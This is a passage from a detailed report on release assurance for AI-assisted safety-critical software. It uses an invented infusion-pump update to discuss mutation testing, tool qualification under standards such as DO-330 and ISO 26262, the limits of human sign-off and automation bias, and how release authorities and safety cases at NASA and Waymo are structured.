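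A high mutation score can also mislead. In the study by Sion and April, the builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95.2% but missed about 15% of the subtler planted faults. Mutation testing only alters existing code, so if the pump has no code for clock changes, no mutant will show that the tests don't cover them.

False oracles, tests that expect the wrong answer, are a more serious problem. Suppose the agent misread the specification and set the battery alarm to 12%, with tests at 11% and 12% that confirm this. Those tests would fail on any mutant that moved the limit, so they could get a perfect mutation score even though the alarm was wrong. Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, so somebody must separately confirm that the expected answers are right.

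Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can expose them. A person should inspect the mutants that survive testing to see which are harmless and which reveal a gap in the tests. The manufacturer should also add mutants based on its own past problem reports. For a pump, an obvious choice would be a mutant that mishandles leading zeros in the rate.

### Qualifying a tool that keeps changing

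If nobody checks a tool's output, the manufacturer needs grounds to trust the tool. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, separates tools that could put an error into the software, such as code generators, from those that help verify it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a tool needs qualification when an organisation relies on its output without full manual verification. DO-330, the companion standard on tools, sets five qualification levels. Tan notes that the level depends on how the tool could affect the software's development and how critical the software is.

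*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs mathematically, lists what the tool's developers would need to do to qualify it under DO-330. They would have to define in writing what the tool does and what it does not cover, plan how to verify it, report and resolve its faults, and make sure projects use only the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

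Under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, the manufacturer judges whether a malfunction of a tool could introduce an error into the product or let one go undetected. If it could, the manufacturer then judges how likely the rest of its process is to prevent or catch the malfunction. A high likelihood puts the tool at confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. A medium likelihood puts it at level 2, and anything lower at level 3.

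IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by what they can do to the product:

- T1 tools, such as a text editor used for notes, produce nothing that contributes to the running program.
- T2 tools support testing or verification. They can miss a defect but cannot create one in the program.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program.

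Under this scheme, an AI test writer or reviewer would be T2 and a coding agent would be T3. An agent that writes, tests and repairs code does both jobs, so the manufacturer should treat it as T3.

All these schemes suit a tool with a stable version and a defined function. A provider can update a language model without changing the product name, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Nobody can completely specify which bugs an AI reviewer will find. Yang and colleagues found upgrades that caught more bugs overall but brought regressions of up to 8.9%, meaning bugs that the older model had caught and the newer one missed. Changing the prompt also changed the results. A manufacturer would therefore have to qualify the model, prompt, settings and surrounding software together. Running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, would keep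 the version stable but would not provide the missing specification.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If an organisation relies on an unverified output in a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

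An engineer can check an AI-written test by comparing it with the requirement, and a bug reported by an AI reviewer by reproducing it. To verify a report of "no faults found", however, the engineer would have to review the code again. Under this rule, a clean AI review can therefore supplement a human review but cannot replace one unless the manufacturer qualifies the tool.

Detailed rules are still being drafted. ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report, TR 5469, whose scope includes using AI to design and develop safety-related functions. The draft series that follows it, TS 22440, also covers using AI to verify those functions, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, says the draft has an appendix on classifying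 and qualifying AI tools. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

Aviation's planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026. Tan describes it as a life cycle for machine-learning components of a product, which is a different problem from using AI to help build the product. EASA's proposals of November 2025 and June 2026 also mainly concern AI systems used in aviation. A manufacturer deciding on a release now therefore has to apply the older tool rules and justify how it interprets them.

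### What may count as release evidence

The following rules are a reasonable reading of this evidence, and no regulator has adopted them as a set.

1. The builder's own tests are development aids. They count towards a release only after someone independent of the builder has checked their expected answers and used planted faults to check their strength.
2. The record states which model, version, prompt and settings produced each piece of evidence, and whether the model had seen the code, the specification or the builder's explanation.
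3. For every test that supports a safety claim, a named person confirms the expected answer against the requirement. How reliably people do this under time pressure is a separate question.
4. A test that cannot run is missing evidence, neither a pass nor a failure of the product. The builder may dispute a test, but only a person outside the build may change or remove it.
5. A bug that an AI reviewer reports counts once someone has reproduced it or confirmed it in the code. A clean report justifies skipping another check only if the manufacturer has qualified the tool, including measuring its miss rate on its own code.
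6. Nobody multiplies the miss rates of two checks without having measured both on the same faults.
7. The team decides before the run what will happen if the evidence is inconclusive. In a trial analysis of an aircraft wing part by Tan, the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short. The rules fixed in advance sent the result to an engineer instead of letting it pass.

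For the pump, confirming the expected answers is the slowest part. At five minutes a test, checking all 10,000 would take 833 hours. Suppose 400 of them, chosen for distinct situations, cover the dose, the alarms, the display, the clock and the log. An engineer and a nurse could check those in about 33 hours and then run mutation testing on that set. The other 9,600 can still serve as regression tests, which would show whether a later update changes what the pump does, even where nobody has confirmed that its present behaviour is right.

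## What a human sign-off on AI-assisted work can and cannot catch

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a piece of work or a release. For the invented pump update, someone has to approve both the code and the tests' expected answers. Suppose the coding agent produces 15,000 lines a week and a careful engineer reads 300 lines an hour. Reading everything would take 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job, before the engineer had opened a test result or asked a question. The reading speed is an assumption, but someone who read twice as fast would still need 25 hours of close concentration a week.

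### When output doubles

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main code. The company did not limit the use of AI coding tools, and by April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

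The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company used AI reviewers to close most of the gap.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. If both figures cover the same period as the 3.1-fold growth, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

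The share of the company's pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

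A merge shows only that a change passed review, so a steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality once review has become easier to pass. The revert rate, the share of changes that undo earlier ones, can hide growth in the number of bad changes. If 20 of 1,000 changes are reverts in one month and 62 of 3,100 are in a later month, the rate is 2% both times, but about three times as many bad changes got through. Reverts also cover only the faults that somebody noticed and traced to a change. The pump's display would freeze about 20 times a year across all hospitals, so the change that caused the fault could easily stay in the code for months.

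*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests in public code had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14% that is usual for human-written ones. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

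*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, in which someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Such pull requests were approved faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members.

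For the pump, the release record should list the engineer who instructed the agent as an author of the change. That engineer's approval is useful, but it cannot also count as the independent review.

### What people miss when the code looks finished

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

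Participants readily identified the visible failures, where a message named the fault. They repaired the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The table shows the outcomes of all 71 tasks.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
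| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Some checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code, were too general to reveal this. A test of cancelled charges was more specific but did not cover refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Even then, the participant would have had to realise that the number on the screen was wrong. In five of the 71 tasks, participants had such evidence in front of them but missed its meaning.

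Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had repaired the defect. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they had not. A release authority would learn very little by asking a reviewer "are you sure?" and more by asking which test would have failed if the refunds were wrong.

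Participants with more programming skill repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, but part of that difference may be the time it took to make the repair.

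The 39% is not an estimate of what a pump reviewer would catch, because these exercises were short, little was at stake, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A professional who had a week and was thinking of a patient's safety might do much better. But two-thirds of the agent's programs in this experiment were faulty, and a reviewer who rarely encounters a fault has less reason to keep looking.

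### Starting from an AI's review

A signer may want to read the AI reviewer's report before opening the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the human review. They asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to review small programs containing planted problems. Of the 72 reviews, a third were unaided, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a review that listed every planted problem and was presented as automated.

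With GPT-4's help, developers reported an average of 11.8 problems per review, compared with 7.7 without it. But they found no more of the planted problems, with a median of 50% in both groups. Outside developers rated the planted problems as more serious than the others. The extra findings were mostly minor, such as a missing comment in code that was easy to understand. The AI review did not save time or make the developers more confident.

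GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had searched as well as they did unaided and then added GPT-4's findings, they would have found about 71%, assuming that they and GPT-4 missed problems independently. Part of the shortfall may be overlap, since GPT-4 could have identified problems that the developers would have found anyway. Tufano and colleagues also found that developers who started from an automated review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those working unaided commented on a wider variety of lines.

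Current AI reviewers find more faults than GPT-4 did, so the exact figures are probably out of date. A better AI review would leave fewer faults for the signer to find, but its list of findings elsewhere in the code would still distract the signer from the ones the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing human reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own. The pump manufacturer can do this at almost no cost.

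### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough, and the EU's AI Act names it as something human overseers should watch for. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies now build and use AI agents makes this bias worse. An agent that works for hours produces plans, commands and code faster than a person can follow. It also keeps asking for permission, which can lead to approval fatigue. If 99 of 100 requests in a day are harmless, the person soon learns that "yes" is nearly always the right answer and may approve the harmful one without reading it.

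People tend to agree with a judgement they see before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

Over time, the reviewer may lose the skill needed for the review. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. An engineer who has approved pump code for three years without writing any may no longer recognise a timing fault. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation between reviewers, and work that keeps their skills in use.

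But attention does not have to fade. In the Python experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They repaired 27.8% of silent defects before this feedback and 51.4% afterwards. They made extra checks about as often as before, but they targeted those checks better and interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert, though only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second group had only six people.

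The layout of a review tool can change how people review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an experiment at Meta with a system that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed repair. When reviewers could see these repairs, their reviews took longer because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well, and they evidently did check it. Review times returned to normal after the team collapsed the repairs, leaving them available on request. However, the experiment measured time, and faster reviews are an improvement only if someone checks the repairs later.

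He and colleagues also found signs that reviewers were still paying attention. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. But people at the same company were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. Individual reviewers can remain conscientious even as the volume of work grows beyond what they can review.

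### Sign-off rules in force

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened its approvals after a series of outages. According to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, one outage lasted almost six hours and left customers unable to make purchases. The reported rule, as summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. An internal briefing had described a "trend of incidents" linked to such changes.

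Amazon disputes much of this. It denied introducing new approval requirements (Fortune, 2026). It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and it attributes that incident to company systems that let a user error have too wide an effect, a cause it describes as unrelated to AI. In a fuller account quoted by Fortune, Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the statement as Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper's reporting in about three weeks.

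The rule's existence is therefore in doubt, but its design is worth examining. By Amazon's account, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, so a rule covering only such code would have missed the one incident that involved AI. The rule would also have to cover changes that a person typed on an AI's advice. Advanced programmers' better results in the Python experiment give some support for senior approval, though even they missed 43% of the silent defects. The reviewer's limited time is a bigger problem. If one senior engineer supports six colleagues who each submit 2,500 AI-assisted lines a week, that engineer would again have to read 15,000 lines in 50 hours.

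Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation, an AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" tag, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The certificate is a contributor's declaration that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The human must also review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add the tag and take full responsibility for the contribution.

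A human sign-off makes it clear who answers for the code. It gives little assurance that the person examined the code well, since the tag looks the same after two minutes of review as after two days. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write down the kernel's rule on AI-assisted code, made no commitment to enforce it. The signer is also the contributor, so a second person's review has to come from the rest of the kernel's process.

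Other open-source projects have made similar choices. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked at 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found policies on AI-assisted contributions in 118 of them and none in the other 882. Of the 118 policies, 74% require a human in the loop, 51% require contributors to disclose AI use and 22% discourage AI use.

The human in these policies is usually the contributor. Some projects are strict. The Ghostty terminal project, for example, requires contributors to be able to explain what their changes do without AI's help. Others use words such as "significant" or "meaningful" to say when contributors must disclose AI use, so each contributor must decide what qualifies.

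None of these rules limits how many lines of code a person may approve in a day or specifies what evidence they must see first. A manufacturer of safety-critical products would have to add both requirements.

### A procedure for the signer

A careful signer can notice that nobody tested a clock change, that a test checks for the battery alarm at 12% when the requirement is 20%, or that a test result belongs to an older version. Even thorough reading is unlikely to reveal that a display will freeze once in 200,000 infusions. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

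**Before the code exists, reviewers should approve what the team will have to demonstrate.** For the pump, an engineer and a nurse would write down the required behaviour with examples. If the display stops updating, the pump must sound an alarm within a stated number of seconds. If the clocks go back during an infusion, the log must still show the order of events and the time between them. Because there is no finished program yet, its behaviour can't influence what they consider correct.

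In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), one Python function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different concern and declared the function correct. The error was not visible in the code without a statement of which method to use, so a human reader would have had the same problem. Both could have checked the function against an agreed example with the right answer.

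Each safety claim should come with its test results and the most serious attempts to find a counterexample, an input that makes the program do the wrong thing. The signer should read both. If the claim is that the display always matches the delivered rate, the signer should look for trials in which someone changed the rate during an alarm, a battery swap or a clock change. Before opening the AI reviewer's report, the signer should also write down at least one way the claim could fail, and then check whether anyone tried it.

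The team should present the change in a form that a person can review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, validation beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answered questions, and a known owner after the merge. A signer who receives a change without these should send it back rather than try to reconstruct them.

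**The signer can reserve line-by-line reading for the hazardous code.** Suppose 1,500 of the week's 15,000 lines can affect the dose, the alarms, the display, the clock or the log. Reading them at a slower 150 lines an hour takes 10 hours. Examining 30 safety claims at 20 minutes each takes another 10. The signer needs 20 hours instead of 50, and spends half that time on the code most likely to hurt somebody.

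A person who knows the pump's hazards should choose these parts, since an agent that misjudged a change could also mislabel it as harmless. The selection must include unchanged code that the hazardous parts depend on, because many bugs in private code are not visible in the changed lines.

The signer leaves 13,500 lines unread, and one of them may freeze the display. Reading a random tenth of those lines would take little effort, but would have only a 1 in 10 chance of including any particular faulty line. A better safeguard is to keep the hazardous parts separate enough that a fault elsewhere cannot affect them, and to test that separation. If the engineers cannot show that the separation works, they have to treat the rest of the code as hazardous too.

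People who agree with Ghostty's rule might add that someone should understand every line, or nobody will be able to diagnose the next failure. This is a good argument for having a named engineer who can explain each part, but it doesn't show that the signer must be able to explain the whole product. He and colleagues list how much a human must understand before code ships as an open question.

The manufacturer should set a limit in advance on how much work one signer reviews in a week, because people close to a deadline are tempted to believe that one more change will fit. If the agent produces twice as much next week, with 3,000 hazardous lines, reading those lines would take all 20 of the signer's hours and leave no time for the evidence. Half of the work should then wait or go to a second qualified signer.

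**The signer needs time and the power to refuse.** The signer's other work has to be cut to make room for the 20 hours. A refusal should stop the release until someone has answered it in writing, and a manager who overrules it should sign the decision in their own name. Otherwise the signer may take the blame for someone else's decision. Signers should be able to refuse because they had too little time, even if they have found no fault. The company should not reward them for the number of approvals they give.

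### Measuring the signer

To estimate what a signer catches, a manufacturer can plant faults, much as mutation testing does to evaluate a set of tests. A colleague prepares the faulty changes, mixes them with ordinary work and keeps a sealed list of the faults. These should be faults that the automated tests and the AI reviewer miss, since only the signer can still stop them.

Suppose the signer catches 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%. With so few faults, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is wide, from about 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow it to about 60% to 78%. At one planted fault a week, however, 20 faults take almost five months and 100 take nearly two years. Pooling results from several signers is quicker, but the average could hide one person who misses most of the faults.

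In the earlier illustration of overlapping checks, the AI-written tests and the AI review together missed 90 of 1,000 faults. A signer who catches 70% of those would leave 27, but across the interval the number left could range from about 14 to about 47. These figures assume that the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, so past problem reports are again a good source of faults to plant.

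The test should include some changes without faults, and the manufacturer also needs to count how many of these the signer rejects. A signer who rejected every change would catch all 20 faults but be useless as a reviewer.

The tests should match ordinary work, with the usual queue and time limit. Signers should know that the company plants faults, but not when. If they expect one in every batch, they will search harder than usual, and the test will overstate how many faults they normally catch. After each test, they should learn what they missed and how they could have found it. People improved between rounds in the Python experiment, which suggests that such feedback may help. Alertness seemed to drop after a single correct program, which suggests that the feedback should come often.

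All of this must take place in a separate copy of the software. Before any release, someone other than the person who planted the faults should compare the release version with the clean one, because a test fault left in a real pump could injure a patient.

If the result is poor, the manufacturer should look first at the signer's workload and the evidence the signer received. A signer who catches 14 of 20 faults when reviewing 1,500 lines a week may catch fewer at 3,000, and replacing the signer would not change that.

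### Signs of an empty sign-off

A manufacturer can look for warning signs in its existing records without planting anything:

- Someone approved 2,000 lines in four minutes, which is a rate of 30,000 lines an hour.
- The signer has refused nothing and asked no questions for months, although the volume has doubled.
- The signer's comments only repeat the AI reviewer's.
- The only reviewer is the person who instructed the agent.
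- The signature is older than the test results, or belongs to a different version from the one the company shipped.
- The signer cannot say, without asking the AI, what the change does and which test would fail if it were wrong.
- After a refusal, a manager found another signer and changed nothing else.

Some of these have innocent explanations. The 2,000 lines may be a list of drug names that the signer had already checked elsewhere, and a good team may go months without submitting anything that should be refused. But a signature on the wrong version has no innocent explanation, because the signer has not approved the software that patients will depend on.

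A record that shows a lot of activity can also be misleading. In the Python experiment, participants made at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, yet they repaired only 28 of the defects. When they succeeded, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, which a company would miss if it judged its reviewers by clicks and comments.

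## Taking and recording the release decision

After a reviewer signs off the pump's code, the release authority decides whether to release the update to hospitals. This person must be senior enough to accept the risk and independent enough of the schedule to refuse it. Managers who meet one of these requirements often don't meet the other.

### Who may say yes

In the US military, who may accept a risk depends on its size. The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades each risk as Low, Medium, Serious or High by the severity and probability of the harm. Under Defense Department policy, a programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. Only the programme executive officer, who typically oversees several programmes, may accept a Serious risk, and only the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official in a service such as the Army, may accept a High one. The appropriate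 official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* reproduces the standard's requirement that a user representative formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Each acceptance covers one configuration under stated operating conditions. If field reports show that the risk is higher or lower than thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

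This rule keeps a manager with a deadline from accepting a grave risk alone, but people can get around it by downgrading the risk for convenience, as they can with defect classes. If D1, the frozen display, drops from Serious to Medium, accepting the risk no longer requires the agreement of a senior officer or the users' representative. The people who grade risks should therefore not report to the manager who would benefit from a lower grade.

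In English health IT, the standard DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees the risk assessment and signs off its documents. The officer needs a current professional registration and experience of managing clinical risk. This protects against engineers who don't know what harm a wrong number can do on a ward. However, the manufacturer chooses and usually pays the officer, and the consultancy Safehand notes that officers often write the documentation themselves. An officer who joins two weeks before the launch can do little more than describe risks that others have already decided how to handle. The standard also does not specify a country of registration, and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) questions whether someone registered abroad, with no knowledge of the National Health Service (NHS), can realistically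 oversee a British assessment.

Version 4.2 of DCB0129, from 2018, is current, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Health bodies must "have regard to" it, and NHS England expects to use stronger legal powers in future revisions. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 found the compliance mechanisms insufficient and the coverage of AI inadequate. NHS England held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, as announced in its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, but has not yet published the revised text.

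NASA separates technical judgement from responsibility for the schedule. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs their agreement, and the people who will be exposed to the risk, or their representatives, must consent. If the manager and the authority disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command.

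Managers under schedule pressure can still defeat such an authority by keeping a problem from reaching it or by reversing the burden of proof. During Columbia's last flight, managers did not pursue engineers' requests for images of the damaged wing. The investigators found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

### Why the criteria come first

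A team that sets its criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the product passes. The pump manufacturer's trial with nurses shows how large the effect can be. To pass, all six nurses must notice the frozen display, which has a 4.7% chance of happening if nurses really miss 40% of freezes. Now suppose one nurse misses the freeze, and the team decides that she was unusually tired and tries six others. If it allows itself up to five groups, the chance that at least one passes is:

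1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵ ≈ 21%

A team can excuse missed release criteria without anyone lying, because each excuse may sound reasonable. If the team discovers that a criterion really was wrong, it can change the criterion, but it should record the reason and then collect new data.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how to turn a general idea of acceptable risk into a test that a product can fail. The team picks a benchmark, derives an acceptance criterion from it, chooses test methods, and turns the criterion into targets with clear pass and fail limits. For the pump, the benchmark is the version that hospitals already use. The criterion is that shipping with D1 must cause fewer serious harms over three months than the 0.1 expected from waiting. Setting the targets takes more care because the harm from D1 depends on several estimates.

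### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicles, stresses that the argument must be sound and comprehensible as well as compelling (Koopman, 2024). A folder of test results alone is not a safety case, because it contains no argument that the results show the system is acceptably safe.

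For the decision on D1, in the invented case, the parts could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over three months, shipping with D1 causes fewer serious harms than waiting for its repair |
| Argument | This is true if nurses miss fewer than eight freezes a year |
| Evidence | Simulated infusions show how often the display freezes, and a simulated shift shows how often nurses notice |
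| Not verified | How closely the simulator matches a ward, and whether only 5% of unnoticed freezes cause serious harm |

Writing out the argument reveals a mistake that separate test reports would not show. The earlier limits of 160 freezes a year and 40% missed are each valid only if the other estimate is right. If the test results only just met both limits, nurses could be missing 160 × 0.4 = 64 freezes a year. That would mean 0.8 expected serious harms in three months, eight times as many as would be expected from waiting.

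The manufacturer therefore needs stricter targets, such as at most 40 freezes a year with at most 20% of them missed, which would allow at most eight missed freezes a year. To support each limit at 95% confidence, it could require no more than five freezes in 1.1 million simulated infusions and no more than one miss among 22 nurses. A hundred machines could run the infusions in about eight days.

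*Toward a Harmonized Approach (2025)* separates criteria for a system's overall performance from criteria for particular scenarios, and also requires an argument about the remaining risk in unknown scenarios. The pump needs all three. The total number of harms measures overall performance, but a freeze during an infusion of a blood-pressure drug could be missed if the manufacturer checks only the total, so that scenario needs its own criterion. The manufacturer has only indirect evidence about unknown scenarios, such as how often new kinds of failure still appear.

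The entry for what nobody verified is the easiest to leave out. The release authority can use it to see which assumptions the decision depends on, and whoever monitors the pumps can use it to see what to watch for. Because the people who wrote the argument already believe it, someone outside the project should look for further gaps.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published more about its release decisions than most companies. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's twelve criteria. Waymo applies them to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

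About half of the criteria concern whether people have done necessary work. They cover the hazard analysis, cybersecurity, the verification of requirements, the handling of bugs according to their worst plausible severity, the tracking of remaining risks, and the monitoring of cars in service. The others concern predicted driving:

- how well the car avoids collisions that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver
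- how many collisions it would have per million miles, at each level of severity, compared with human drivers
- how often it stops wrongly, gets stranded or holds up traffic
- how well it obeys the rules of the road
- how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists
- how it performs in situations with a high potential for injury.

To predict collisions, Waymo replays recorded journeys with the new software in control. It also drives on public roads with a trained operator aboard and, when the operator takes over, simulates what would have happened otherwise. Webb and Smith (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, argue that simulation provides scale and that real driving adds credibility. They acknowledge considerable uncertainty in modelling how people would have reacted to the car and in choosing the human benchmark.

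Waymo's "escalated issues" are close to accepted defects. They are risks that stay above "very low" after mitigation. Someone must review and approve each one, and the team must resolve it within a set time.

Approval at Waymo has three tiers. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation starts, and later approves or refuses the release. Webb and Smith describe its members as executives from safety, engineering and product. If the evidence does not show readiness, Waymo delays the release while it deals with the critical issues.

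No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past. They also concede that nobody can yet combine the different risks into one number, so the board has to weigh twelve kinds of evidence by judgement. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because the paper leaves out the targets.

### When a company judges its own readiness

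Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, gets a large bonus if the release is on time and will dismiss the assessor for refusing to sign. The assessor can't turn to senior managers for help because they face similar pressure, up to a chief executive who needs the launch to secure the next round of funding. Koopman concludes that outcomes will follow incentives whatever people's intentions are.

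ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, sets four levels of independence for people who confirm safety work. At the highest level, the assessor comes from outside the department that did the work. Koopman thinks this doesn't cover failures among the managers above both departments. By his definition, a review is independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. An assessor whose share options would become worthless if the launch were delayed would not meet this definition, even if nobody pressured them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. For life-critical systems, it also requires an outside body to accredit their independence.

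Waymo has some of these protections. A team separate from the people who developed or ran its release methods writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias, but they all work for Waymo. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited its safety case programme. TÜV SÜD reviewed documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme follows an industry best practice and an international standard. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, but it is not an outside decision that a particular software version is safe.

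Public authorities also have a say in release decisions. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo cites the state motor vehicle department's approval of an amendment to its driverless deployment in November 2025. Replying to a reader, Koopman called Waymo's safety claims overstated and said he expected it to be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. Waymo's recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses shows that an elaborate process can miss a specific danger.

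An outside assessor has limits too, since the company holds most of the data and knows its product best. Koopman's strongest practical argument for independent assessment is that if nobody can release the product without the assessor's approval, managers who want to meet the deadline have to put their effort into passing the assessment. This works only if a refusal stops the release, so he advises checking whether the assessor has a veto and whether the opinion is in writing.

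### A yes with limits

Favarò and colleagues treat approval as a decision about both whether and how to deploy the software. Waymo can roll it out gradually, exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, and divide those miles between cities. A cap limits the harm if the software is more dangerous than predicted. If Waymo predicted one serious injury per 10 million miles and allowed 2 million miles, it would expect 0.2 injuries. If the true rate were five times higher, the expected number would still be only one.

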